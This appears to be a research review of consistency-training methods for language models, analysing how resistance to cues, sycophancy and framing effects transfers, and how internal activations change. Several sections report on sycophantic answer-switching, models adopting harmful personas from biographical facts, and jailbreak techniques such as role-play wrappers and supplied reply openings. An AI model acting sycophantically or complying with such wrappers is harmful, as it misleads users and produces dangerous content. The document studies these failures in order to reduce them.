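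Some tests keep the cue's form but change its contents. Gautam and colleagues put up to 32 innocuous biographical facts about a famous person into the prompt, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained on facts about Hitler and tested 44 figures, 43 of whom were not in the training data. Before BCT, the model given 32 facts took on the identity of a harmful figure in 93% of answers. After BCT, it did not take on the identity of any figure. Training on facts about Gandhi gave the same result.

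The apparently complete transfer is evidence that the effect extends to new people, but not that it extends to new questions, because the four test questions were also in the pool of 19 that supplied the training prompts. About 40 of the 200 training pairs therefore probably showed the model a good answer to a test question. BCT also stopped the model from taking on harmless identities, which it had done in 97% of answers before training, so the model seems to have learned to disregard biographical facts in general.

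ACT transferred less evenly. The model no longer answered as Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi, but it still answered as Attila in every test and as Genghis Khan in 83% of tests. Gautam and colleagues suggest that ACT suppressed figures with a clear ideology, like Hitler, but not figures whom the prompt described mainly through biographical details.

Han and colleagues trained models to mention safety facts unprompted, then tested them on questions from different safety domains, so the models had to supply facts that never appeared in their training pairs. OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers for two of the three models and about equally well for the third. It also made Llama 3.1 8B too cautious, lowering its score for handling harmless versions of the questions from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale of 0 to 1.

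### New prompt formats

Flip-Flop Consistency trains a model toward the majority answer across many prompt templates. It has no cue to reword, so the corresponding test uses new templates. Hejabi and colleagues held back the last five templates of each of four data sets that test inference between sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the first five templates of each set, and then on the first ten for the three ANLI sets, which have 15 templates each.

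Training on five templates was enough to raise both agreement and F1 on the held-out templates. More templates usually helped further, but results on the third ANLI set were slightly worse with ten than with five. They improved again with 15, but ANLI has only 15 templates, so none were held out and that gain doesn't measure performance on new templates. The gain on RTE beyond five templates doesn't either, because RTE has only ten.

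Hejabi and colleagues also trained on each of eight data sets separately and tested each time on the other ten, which makes 80 pairs. Agreement between templates rose by 7.5 points on average, compared with 11.6 points when they trained and tested on the same data set. It rose in 64 of the 80 pairs, and F1 rose in 74.

The gain didn't depend on the two data sets having the same type of task. They share a type in only 23 of the 80 pairs, for example when both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other 57 pairs go from one type to another, such as from completing a story to working out what a pronoun refers to.

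| Trained on | Change in agreement on other data sets | Change in F1 on other data sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | +8.9 | +7.8 |
| ANLI, first set | +8.7 | +9.4 |
| HellaSwag | +8.1 | +2.8 |
| COPA | +7.4 | +11.8 |
| StoryCloze | +7.3 | +11.2 |
| ANLI, second set | +6.9 | +5.5 |
| ANLI, third set | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| RTE | +5.9 | +8.1 |

The averages are somewhat inflated, because Hejabi and colleagues excluded three data sets as training sources after the method did poorly on them. They also didn't test a control model fine-tuned on its own answers without the majority vote. Part of the gain could come from practice at answering in the expected form, which would help on any of these data sets.

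Chua and colleagues tested whether training against a cue also makes a model answer more consistently when someone rewords the question itself. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. They used entropy to measure the spread of the model's ten answers. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and an even split between two options gives 1 bit.

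BCT nearly removed the influence of a user's guess on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did not make the model's answers more consistent when questions were simply reworded. The model scored 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT, where a lower score means more consistent answers. The self-training control, which was fine-tuned on the model's own answers to clean prompts, also scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower score was possible.

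### Eight other kinds of cue

Chua and colleagues trained on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested the model on eight others, with questions from data sets they hadn't trained on. The table gives the BRR in percent, except for "Are you sure?" and text order, where it gives the rate at which the model changed its answer. Chua and colleagues assume this rate would be zero for an unbiased model.

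| Cue | Before training | Self-training control | BCT | BCT divided by before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
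| Examples that suggest judging a bet by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Two texts to compare, shown in swapped order | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The average fell from 43% to 27%, the 37% reduction that Chua and colleagues report. The control, which was trained without cues, fell to 38%, so about 5 of the 16 points came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers. BCT ended about 29% below the control, the better measure of what the paired prompts added.

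The share of BCT's effect that the control also produces varies by cue. For the black squares, the control reduced cue-following by 18 points and BCT reduced it by 31. For inserted arguments, the control made the model more likely to follow the cue, so BCT was 13 points lower than the control but 8 points lower than the original model. BCT beat the control on every cue except text order, where they were about equal.

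One appendix table in the paper swaps the rows for irrelevant facts and inserted arguments, but the accuracy figures support the order shown here. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 51% of questions correctly when the prompt contained an irrelevant fact, and only 13.5% when it contained an argument for a wrong option. BCT raised accuracy with an inserted argument to 18%, far below the 59% the same model reached with no cue. A user who argues for a wrong answer can therefore still mislead the BCT model most of the time.

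It is hard to predict which cues the training will transfer to. Chua and colleagues consider the example with a wrong answer and the wrong answer inserted as the model's own reply to be closest to the training cue, because both state that a particular option is correct. BCT removed 71% of the effect for one and 26% for the other. It removed 59% of the effect of the black squares, which contain no claim about the answer. The researchers found no clear pattern in these differences. They suggest that the effect of arguments is hard to reduce because the model copies flawed reasoning steps from the prompt, whereas the other cues draw it toward an answer.

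BCT generalized much better to other cues when the training cue was phrased in varied ways. When Chua and colleagues trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, the BRR on the eight other cues fell to 0.63 of its original value. With a single phrasing it fell only to 0.80, and the control, which had no cue in its training data, reached 0.88. Using one phrasing therefore lost about two thirds of BCT's advantage over the control. A model that sees only one phrasing may learn to disregard that particular sentence, which probably helps less when the phrasing varies during training.

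The amount of data mattered less. When only 2% of the training examples were BCT pairs, the BRR on the eight cues still fell to 66% of its original value. The effect of training on direct answers also carried over to written-out reasoning, where the average BRR was 30%, compared with 27% when the training data included reasoning.

### The same test with harder questions

Imran and colleagues also tested transfer when they compared BCT and RMCT on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They trained on one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on five others from Chua and colleagues' set. Training on suggestions had barely changed the effect of the argument cue.

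On the trained cue, BCT reduced switches to the cued option more than RMCT did. Across the five other cues on gpt-oss-20b, however, BCT's average switching rate was not significantly different from the untrained model's, while RMCT's was significantly lower. BCT failed mainly because it made the model more likely to follow a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods did equally well on the other cues.

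The rise in switching on the inserted-reply cue doesn't seem to be a general fault of BCT. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, the rate for the same kind of cue fell from 33% to 25%. When Imran and colleagues added a second cue to the training data, a set of examples with wrong answers, BCT and RMCT reduced switching on the remaining cues by similar amounts. Adding the second cue also gave BCT 50% more training steps, so either the extra variety or the extra training could explain the improvement.

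BCT's gains were smaller throughout than those Chua and colleagues reported. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the test questions were harder than the training questions, but they did not test that explanation. If they are right, a developer who trains on easy questions should expect less protection on hard ones, where a model may be more likely to rely on a cue.

Gautam and colleagues found a similar limit within sycophancy. On Gemma 3 4B, AttCT nearly removed the effect of a suggested answer on MMLU questions, but the model still gave the sycophantic answer on 77% of a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic. Gautam and colleagues report that none of their methods could handle that test.

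### Option order and longer conversations

In Chua and colleagues' test, BCT failed most clearly on option order. They asked the model which of two texts was better, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, then asked again with the texts swapped. The model changed its preference in 51% of cases before training and 49% after BCT, about the same as the control's 48%.

Those rates are hard to interpret because a rate near 50% could mean that position swayed the model or that it often couldn't tell which text was better. A model that always preferred the first text would change its preference every time the texts were swapped, and one that chose at random would change it half the time. BCT trained the model on its own answers to other questions, which gave it no better way to compare two texts.

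Chua and colleagues also suggest that the other cues add text to the prompt, which a model can learn to ignore, while changing the order adds none. If this is right, BCT teaches a model to discount suspicious passages more than to answer the same question consistently.

Some evidence suggests that the effect does extend to longer conversations, although none of BCT's training prompts contained a second turn. In the "Are you sure?" test, the model first answered a question, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. The user then expressed doubt, and the model answered again with written reasoning. BCT cut the rate of changed answers from 50% to 17%, compared with 39% for the control.

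A model that never changed its answers would also do well on this test, because the test only uses questions the model first answered correctly. Testing questions it first got wrong would show whether BCT also makes it less likely to correct its mistakes. Some answers may also change because the model writes out its reasoning the second time, and not because the user expressed doubt.

Gautam and colleagues found that none of their consistency methods protected the model when they moved the same biographical facts from before the question to after it. The training prompts had always put the facts first. BCT had extended to 43 people who weren't in the training data, so for this failure the position of the cue mattered more than its contents.

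### Training against one failure and testing another

In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on four. The table gives the BRR on suggested answers as a share of its original value, the rate of harmful answers to wrapped requests, and a frustration score, which is a judge's rating from 0 to 10 averaged over 20 turns in which the user rejects every answer. The last column gives the increase in harmful answers when someone else supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Lower is better in every column.

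| Training | BRR, share of original | Harmful answers | Frustration | Increase from supplied opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLPCT on suggested answers | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT on wrapped harmful requests | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT on calm replies to rejection | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training for calm gave the worst result. BCT taught the model to reply calmly after repeated rejection, and the model's frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which helps with an impatient user but is wrong when it should refuse.

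A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning on cooperative answers weakens refusals whether or not the prompts contain rejection. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same calm replies to clean prompts, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the damage appeared on a test that a developer working on frustration might not think to run.

Training on suggested answers nearly removed the effect of suggestions but raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. MLPCT also made frustration worse when Gautam and colleagues used it to train directly on frustrated conversations, so matching MLP states may work poorly for long conversations whatever the training data.

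The positive results are weaker than they first appear. After BCT on wrapped harmful requests, the effect of a suggested answer fell to 0.42 of its original value, and frustration fell almost as far as it did with training for calm. But the training did not reduce harmful answers, its intended target, which went from 49% to 51%. It is hard to see how resistance to misleading wrappers could carry over to suggestions without appearing on the wrappers themselves. Fine-tuning on any of the model's own answers might have caused part of the drop, as it did in Chua and colleagues' control, and this experiment had no such control. A judge might also give low frustration scores to a model that had only become terse.

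The last column may contain an error. A supplied opening increased harmful answers by 34 to 40 points after the three kinds of training, compared with 52 without training, so all three seem to have made the model more resistant. But in their separate experiment on supplied openings, Gautam and colleagues report an increase of 36 points for untrained Gemma 3 27B and 52 for untrained Llama 3.1 8B. If the 52 in this table is Llama's figure, Gemma started at about 36 and none of the three methods changed it much.

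Gautam and colleagues also say in their introduction that MLPCT training on suggestions improves performance on jailbreaks. The change for wrapped requests was only from 49% to 47%, so this claim depends on the results for supplied openings.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. The 87% figure fits this rule, but the rule rests on three training runs with one model. It is also hard to apply in advance, because someone has to know which correction a new situation needs.

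### Choices between options that both have value

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer or behaviour with an agreed standard. But the central question about framing is whether training a model to choose the same way under one pair of equivalent wordings makes it do so under other pairs, when either option is defensible. None of the experiments above trained a model on one kind of framing and then tested it on gain and loss wordings, or on a default (an option that applies unless the person rejects it).

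Two of Chua and colleagues' cues come fairly close. One test described a bet, its odds and its outcome, and asked whether the bet had been worth taking. The correct judgment depends on the expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability, but the examples in the prompt made it look as though it depended on the outcome. BCT lowered the BRR from 34% to 25%, while the control stayed at 33%, and accuracy on these bets rose from 52% to 62%.

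This is some evidence that BCT helps a model weigh options by their value when irrelevant information would bias its choice. But the bets have a right answer, so a model could pass the test and still, in the outbreak problem, which has none, take the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

Comparing two texts in swapped order is closer to a matter of preference, and BCT did no better there than the control. Gain or loss wording is also more like a change of order than a user's guess, because neither the "saved" text nor the "deaths" text contains an extra sentence for the model to ignore. If Chua and colleagues are right about why BCT did not help with order, a model trained to ignore suggestions would probably still show a framing effect.

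Flip-Flop Consistency is more promising in one respect, because its templates differ in their whole phrasing and its gains carried over to new templates and tasks. But it has not been tested on wordings that push toward opposite options, which can leave its vote tied.

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, studied how training on one framing affects others. Their aim was the reverse of consistency training, as they wanted to make a model more gullible toward one style of claim for use in simulating misinformation. They restated factual claims in five styles, such as appeals to authority or consensus, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each claim was true. For false claims in one chosen style, they cut the weight of the training signal to 30%, so the model got less correction for mistakes there.

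The table shows the average probability the model gave to false claims being true, with normal training and with weaker correction for claims that appealed to authority. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Style of the false claim | Normal training | Weaker correction for authority | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 52.9% | 58.5% | +5.6 |
| Authority | 56.9% | 62.2% | +5.3 |
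| Consensus | 61.8% | 67.2% | +5.4 |
| Emotional | 59.2% | 63.9% | +4.7 |
| Prestige | 49.5% | 54.4% | +4.9 |
| Sensationalist | 43.1% | 48.4% | +5.3 |

When De Lima and colleagues weakened correction for one style, the change was about as large for every other style as for that one, though they call this partial spillover. The same was true, apart from small differences, when they weakened correction for each of the other styles.

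The differences between the styles, however, barely changed. After normal training, the model was 18.7 percentage points more likely to judge a false claim true if it appealed to consensus than if it was sensationalist. After the altered training, the gap was 18.8 points. In both cases the model was only about 54% accurate at telling true claims from false ones, where guessing would give 50%, so these figures may not hold for a more capable model.

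A test of transfer to new gain and loss wordings needs to measure both wordings of each new question and compare the gap in the model's choices before and after training. Training on one pair of wordings could make a model more cautious everywhere, so that it chose the sure programme more often under every wording while the gap stayed as wide as before. A lower rate of gambling under a new "deaths" wording would then look like transfer, although the model's choice would still depend on the framing as much as ever.

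## What changes inside the model

Training pairs show a model which answers to give but don't determine how it arrives at them, and at least three solutions fit the same pairs. The model might learn to ignore a familiar phrase, discounting any remark that resembles "I think the answer is C". It might learn to recover the plain question from whatever text surrounds it. Or it might form a stable choice, favouring one option for reasons that don't depend on how the options are described. All three produce the clean answer on the training prompts, but they would lead to different behaviour on other prompts.

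| What the model learned | Reworded cue | New kind of cue | Two wordings with no added text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore a familiar phrase | Resists if the new wording resembles the old | Follows the cue | Choice still depends on the wording |
| Recover the plain question | Resists | Resists | Choices agree only if the model converts both wordings into one form |
| Hold a stable choice | Resists | Resists | Choices agree |

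The last column matters most for framing. A model in the second row would have to convert both outbreak texts into something like "200 live and 400 die" to make the same choice on each.

The behavioural results don't fit any row exactly, because BCT weakened the effect of several kinds of cue that weren't used in training but didn't change the effect of option order. Activations are a second kind of evidence. If the model recovers the plain question, its activations on that question should be similar with and without the cue. If it ignores familiar phrases, they should be similar only when the phrase is familiar. If it has a stable choice, it could process the two prompts quite differently and still choose the same option.

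### BCT and ACT change activations differently

Irpan and colleagues tracked the losses of both BCT and ACT while training Gemma 3 4B to resist a user's suggested answer. Training with BCT increased ACT's loss, the distance between the model's activations on prompts with and without the suggestion. Training with ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. This suggests that the two methods change the model differently, even though both made it about equally resistant to the suggestion.

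This counts against the idea that BCT restores the activations the model originally had on the clean prompt. However, the plotted distance appears to be ACT's own loss, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Fine-tuning shifts activations in general, which adds to the distance even if the trained model treats the wrapped and clean prompts alike. A better measure would compare the trained model's own activations on the two prompts.

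ACT's small effect on BCT's loss is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BCT's loss covers every token of the saved answer, while the cue mostly affects the few tokens that decide the choice. For example, if training raises the probability of the right letter from 0.3 to 0.8 in a 100-token answer, the average loss per token falls by only about 0.01.

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the cue acts only in the later layers by applying ACT to Gemma 2 2B and updating only the second half of its layers. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 48.9% of the time before training, 60.0% after this partial update, and 64.0% when they updated every layer, so updating the later layers gave most of the gain.

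### Methods that match internal states make similar changes

Gautam and colleagues repeated the loss comparison on Gemma 3 4B with four methods. Training with any of the three that match internal states (ACT, AttCT and MLPCT) also lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mostly lowered only its own loss.

To compare the changes directly, they then ran the original model and each method's trained model on the same 300 cued questions and averaged the difference in activations. For each method, this gives a direction, a list of 2,560 numbers that describes how training shifted the model's activations. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For two random directions with this many numbers, it is typically about 0.02 above or below 0.

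At layer 13, the directions from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the MLP output. BCT's cosine similarity with these methods was near zero at that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the MLP output of layer 28. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the control, did not share the common direction. When Gautam and colleagues added the direction from ACT, AttCT or MLPCT to the original model, the later activations shifted much as they did with the other two.

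They also copied activations from trained models into the original one, on questions where the original had followed the wrong suggestion and a model trained with a state-matching method had not. Copying a single activation from the ACT model, at layer 26 of the residual stream, made the original model answer correctly on 78% of these questions. Copying activations from the BCT model had little effect.

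The evidence that BCT makes a different correction is weak, because BCT had not reduced the cue's effect on Gemma 3 4B in this study. BCT's direction therefore comes from a model that still followed the cue, and copying that model's activations could not be expected to help. The copying test also favoured the other methods because it used only questions on which one of them had succeeded. The comparison by Irpan and colleagues is better evidence on this point because their BCT worked.

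Another test could hardly have failed. Gautam and colleagues added a method's direction at one layer, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer, which removed the effect on the answer. They conclude that the residual stream carries the effect for all four methods. But if they added and subtracted at the same token, as their set-up suggests, the subtraction restores the original state, so the answer has to return to what it was.

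Gautam and colleagues tested whether role-play and similar wrappers get harmful answers by drawing a model's attention away from the request. In three models without consistency training, the wrappers did draw attention to themselves, but by about the same amount whether or not the model complied. The amount of attention a wrapper receives therefore doesn't explain whether it works, and a model could learn to resist a wrapper without paying less attention to it.

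### Renamed variables and the limits of copying activations

A pair of questions with no added text is a closer analogue of framing. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) studied one such case with yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. A typical question from the CLadder data set gives the chance that a husband sets an alarm and the chance that the alarm rings, then asks whether ringing is less likely than silence. The second version replaces the names with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃ but keeps the numbers, causal structure and right answer. Models tend to answer the placeholder version less accurately.

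Yu considered whether removing the names deprives the model of information it uses, or whether the information is still in its activations but the model misreads it. To find out, Yu trained models on both versions and examined what changed.

Unlike BCT, the method, called Vernier, uses labels. It trains the model on the correct answer to both versions of a question and adds a penalty when the two sets of answer probabilities differ. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 held-out CLadder questions, plus the accuracy gap on CRASS, a different question set that none of the models trained on.

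| Training | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders | Gap | Gap on CRASS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Labels, names only | 85.0% | 75.5% | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| Labels, names only, plus agreement between two noisy runs | 96.5% | 78.0% | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Labels, both versions | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| Vernier | 87.0% | 89.0% | −2.0 | 25.0 |

On CLadder, nearly all the improvement came from the labelled pairs, and the penalty for disagreement added little. In the third row, training rewarded agreement between two runs on the same prompt, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. This made the gap larger, so rewarding agreement in general did not teach the model to disregard names.

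To look for lost information, Yu trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which group of variable names a question used. Yu trained it on questions with names and tested it on the versions with placeholders. Its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% before Vernier to 69.5% after. Accuracy should have fallen if training had closed the gap by discarding the story. The probe can work without the names because words such as "ringing" remain in the text.

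Yu concludes that the models still had the information but misread it. But the probe identifies a question's story, while the right answer depends on the numbers and the causal structure, which both versions give in full. A model could recognise that a question is about alarms and still get the calculation wrong.

Yu also tested the untrained model by replacing its activation for the placeholder version with its activation for the version with names, at the last token of the prompt and about four fifths of the way through the layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer then matched the answer to the version with names on 97% of questions, compared with 68.5% when the activation came from a random other question.

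In a further control, copying the activation from a different question that the model had answered the same way gave a 96.5% match, almost as high as copying it from the right question. By that layer, the activation seems to hold mainly the model's yes or no. Copying it transfers the answer but doesn't show whether the model represented the two questions alike. The same limit probably applies to the 78% result that Gautam and colleagues obtained at a late layer.

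The untrained model's gap on CLadder also leaves little to explain. It was only about 2 points on 1,000 held-out questions, which could be chance, and the model answered about 55% of them correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The gap was much larger on CRASS, but Yu ran the probe and copying tests on CLadder.

### Whether the invariance holds on other data

Consistency training was used earlier in computer vision. Irpan and colleagues note that by 2020 researchers were training image networks to produce similar activations for a picture and a rotated copy of it. A network could learn to do this only for the kinds of picture it trained on. Researchers can check for the same limitation in text with Yu's renamed questions, by training a model to disregard names in one data set and testing it on renamed questions from another.

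Vernier, trained only on CLadder, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap on all 274 CRASS questions from 35.0 to 23.7 points. On 1,000 questions from a third set, e-CARE, the gap fell only from 20.7 to 18.7. When Yu trained the model on questions from all three sets, the CRASS gap fell to 5.5 points on the 200-question sample, and the e-CARE gap fell to 16.5. Most of the CRASS gap therefore closed only after training on similar questions.

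Even the partial transfer may not come from seeing both versions. In the table above, the training runs that never included a placeholder cut the CRASS gap to 28.0 and 25.5 points, and Vernier cut it to 25.0. With 200 questions, these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so practice on causal questions might explain much of the improvement.

Yu also changed the style of the placeholders, which is the closest match here to a reworded cue. After training on X₁, X₂ and so on, Qwen2.5-7B's gap on names such as VAR_A and VAR_B fell from 11 points to zero. The larger Qwen2.5-14B's gap on those names widened from 8.5 to 14.5 points, because accuracy on them rose from 53.0% to 77.5% while accuracy on the original names rose further, from 61.5% to 92.0%. The larger model had learned something partly specific to the placeholders in its training data.

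### Agreement that includes wrong answers

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, took 1,121 school-level math word problems from GSM8K and changed the numbers while keeping the method of solution, which gave 6,701 variants. A model that understands the method should solve every variant of a problem. Because the variants have different answers, "agreement" here means succeeding or failing on them together.

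They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write short computer programs that solve the problems, using correct programs as targets. The training did not pair variants or penalize differences between them. The table shows results from training on text in which typed variables replaced names and numbers; training on the original text gave nearly the same results.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
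| Accuracy on original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Difference | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Right on the original, wrong on at least one variant | 431 problems | 212 problems |
| Wrong on the original, right on at least one variant | 167 problems | 87 problems |
| Wrong on the original and on every variant | 20 problems | 48 problems |

After training, the model's results varied much less across versions of the same problem. The number of problems where it solved the original but failed a variant fell by about half, but the number it got wrong in every version more than doubled. Before training, it failed every variant of roughly one in nine of the original problems it got wrong, and afterwards it did so for more than one in three. Zhou and colleagues read 20 of these consistent failures and found that the model often repeated the same mistake, or the same few,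 across the variants.

The gain did not carry over to other settings. When the same model reasoned in words instead of writing a program, it solved the original but missed at least one variant on 584 problems, compared with 611 before training. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy fell slightly and the gap between originals and variants stayed at about 21 points.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the result as "consistency without correctness". That overstates it, because accuracy rose by about 5 points on both originals and variants. The failure to close the gap between the two is also less certain than it appears. The problem counts in the table allow for rounding, but the accuracy figures don't. With rounding allowed, accuracy on the variants rose from 76.0% to 83.1%, and the counts imply that the gap shrank from about 7 points to 5. Around 8% of the variants have a wrong answer in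 the key, so even a perfect model would show a gap, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing these variants changes their results only modestly.

The doubling of consistent failures is a warning for consistency training, where agreement is the goal. A model that applies the same wrong procedure to every version of a problem can score as well on agreement as one that understands the problem.

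### Does fine-tuning on saved answers memorize wording?

Han and colleagues argue that models trained on saved answers, as in BCT, "merely memorize the surface forms" of their training data, and they give this as a reason to prefer OPCT. For the general tendency to memorize, they cite an earlier comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Their own experiments tested sycophancy on new questions with the same format of cue, and refusals on new harmful requests in the same role-play style. BCT nearly eliminated harmful answers on the refusal test, which a model that had only memorized particular prompts could not have done. Any memorization must therefore be of the cue's style. The most relevant test of that claim used an attacker that searched for new wordings, and OPCT's advantage there was a few percentage points on average.

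Other explanations fit OPCT's advantages equally well. For example, BCT used a higher learning rate in the refusal experiment, and it doesn't give the model practice at recovering once its own reasoning has started to follow the cue. Neither explanation requires the model to have memorized anything. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b on general tests after BCT doesn't require memorization either.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Chua and colleagues found that BCT carried over to other cues much less well when it trained on a single phrasing, which suggests that the model learns the wording when the wording never varies. But Gautam and colleagues needed fewer than 200 pairs with one fixed instruction to make models resist paraphrases of it too. In their models trained on harmful advice about extreme sports, no reworded instruction produced misaligned answers more than 3% of the time. Neither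 study ran OPCT on the same data.

A direct test would split both the questions and the phrasings of the cue into a training half and a test half. Researchers would train one model with BCT and another with OPCT until each method had removed the same share of the cue's effect on the training questions with the training phrasings. They would then measure the BRR on all four combinations of question half and phrasing half.

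| What the model learned | Trained question, trained phrasing | Trained question, new phrasing | New question, trained phrasing | New question, new phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The saved answers | Low | Low | High | High |
| The phrasing | Low | High | Low | High |
| To disregard the suggestion itself | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If BCT matched the second row and OPCT the third, that would support Han and colleagues' claim. Reordering the options of a training question would also help check for memorized answers, because a model that had memorized the letter would keep giving that letter even when it labeled a different option.

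## Why agreement across wordings does not make preferences coherent

A model could give the same answer however a question is worded and still have incoherent preferences. Consistency training compares the answers to one question asked in two ways, but coherence also depends on the answers to different questions. For example, a model's preferences are incoherent if it chooses a clinic over a school, the school over a bridge, and the bridge over the clinic.

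### Cycles and the money pump

A preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, breaks transitivity, which requires A over C. Suppose an assistant that advises a town on spending prefers a clinic to a school, the school to a bridge, and the bridge to the clinic. No ranking of the three projects yields these choices, because whichever project is ranked first loses to one of the others.

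The usual argument against cycles is the money pump. Suppose the assistant can trade on the town's behalf, holds a contract for the bridge, and will pay $1,000 to swap any contract for one it prefers. A trader offers it the school for the bridge, then the clinic for the school, then the bridge for the clinic. It accepts all three and ends up with the bridge and $3,000 less. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the loss would fall on the person the model acts for.

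The argument assumes that the assistant doesn't notice the pattern. A chooser who remembered the first two trades could refuse the third, but a model that handles each trade in a separate conversation can't remember the earlier ones unless a developer supplies that memory. Cycles also matter when nobody exploits them, because the recommendation depends on which comparison comes first. If the town compares the clinic with the school and then the winner with the bridge, it builds the bridge. If it starts with the school and the bridge, it builds the clinic.

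### What zero loss leaves open

Each prompt can be drawn as a point, with a link between two prompts whenever training penalizes a difference between their answers. If a developer writes each of the town's three comparisons in a gain wording and a loss wording, there are six points and three links. When the training loss is zero, linked prompts get the same answer.

| Comparison | Choice, gain wording | Choice, loss wording | Gap |
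| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic or school | Clinic | Clinic | 0 |
| School or bridge | School | School | 0 |
| Bridge or clinic | Bridge | Bridge | 0 |

This model has no framing effect, but it has the same cycle under both wordings. Adding paraphrases or swapping the order of the options adds points to each group but doesn't connect the groups. The developer also can't link a clinic-or-school prompt to a school-or-bridge prompt, because the two questions offer different options and there is no reason for their answers to match.

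With three options there are three pairs, and a model that ignores wording can answer each pair in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Six of these correspond to the six possible rankings, and the other two are the cycle and its reverse. Each pattern gives a loss of zero. The transitive share shrinks quickly as the number of options grows:

| Options | Pairs | Patterns with zero loss | Transitive patterns | Transitive share |
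| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

A real model doesn't pick its pattern of choices at random, so these shares are not the odds that it is coherent. If its choices depend mostly on cost, for example, they will tend to follow a ranking by cost regardless of the training. The counts only show how little the loss itself contributes to coherence. Training might still reduce cycles as a side effect, but none of the studies of BCT, ACT, OPCT or RMCT described above counted cycles before and after training.

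Agreement does remove a cycle that the wordings caused. Suppose the model ranks three projects clinic, school, bridge under the gain wording and in the reverse order under the loss wording. If someone compares clinic with school and school with bridge in the gain wording, then bridge with clinic in the loss wording, the model will choose clinic over school, school over bridge, and bridge over clinic. If the gain wording is the reference for all three comparisons, the model learns to give the same ranking under the loss wording, and the cycle disappears.

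However, if the reference is the gain wording for the first two comparisons and the loss wording for the third, training produces the cycle under both wordings, in a model that had a clear ranking under each. A majority vote can do the same:

| Wording | Ranking | Clinic or school | School or bridge | Bridge or clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Clinic, school, bridge | Clinic | School | Clinic |
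| Second | School, bridge, clinic | School | School | Bridge |
| Third | Bridge, clinic, school | Clinic | Bridge | Bridge |
| Majority | None | Clinic | School | Bridge |

Each wording gives a proper ranking, but the majority answers across wordings form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. Flip-Flop Consistency relies on such majority votes. Hejabi and colleagues tested it on questions with right answers, where most wordings should favour the same answer. On questions of preference, it could train a model to have cyclic preferences.

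### A penalty on the cycle itself

A loss that bears on cycles needs the answers to all three comparisons in one term. Write p_AB for the probability that the model chooses A over B, and suppose that its choices come from noisy rankings, meaning that it draws a complete ranking each time and answers according to it. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". All three together would be a cycle, and the failure of all three would be the reverse cycle. Averaging over the rankings gives

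1 ≤ p_AB + p_BC + p_CA ≤ 2

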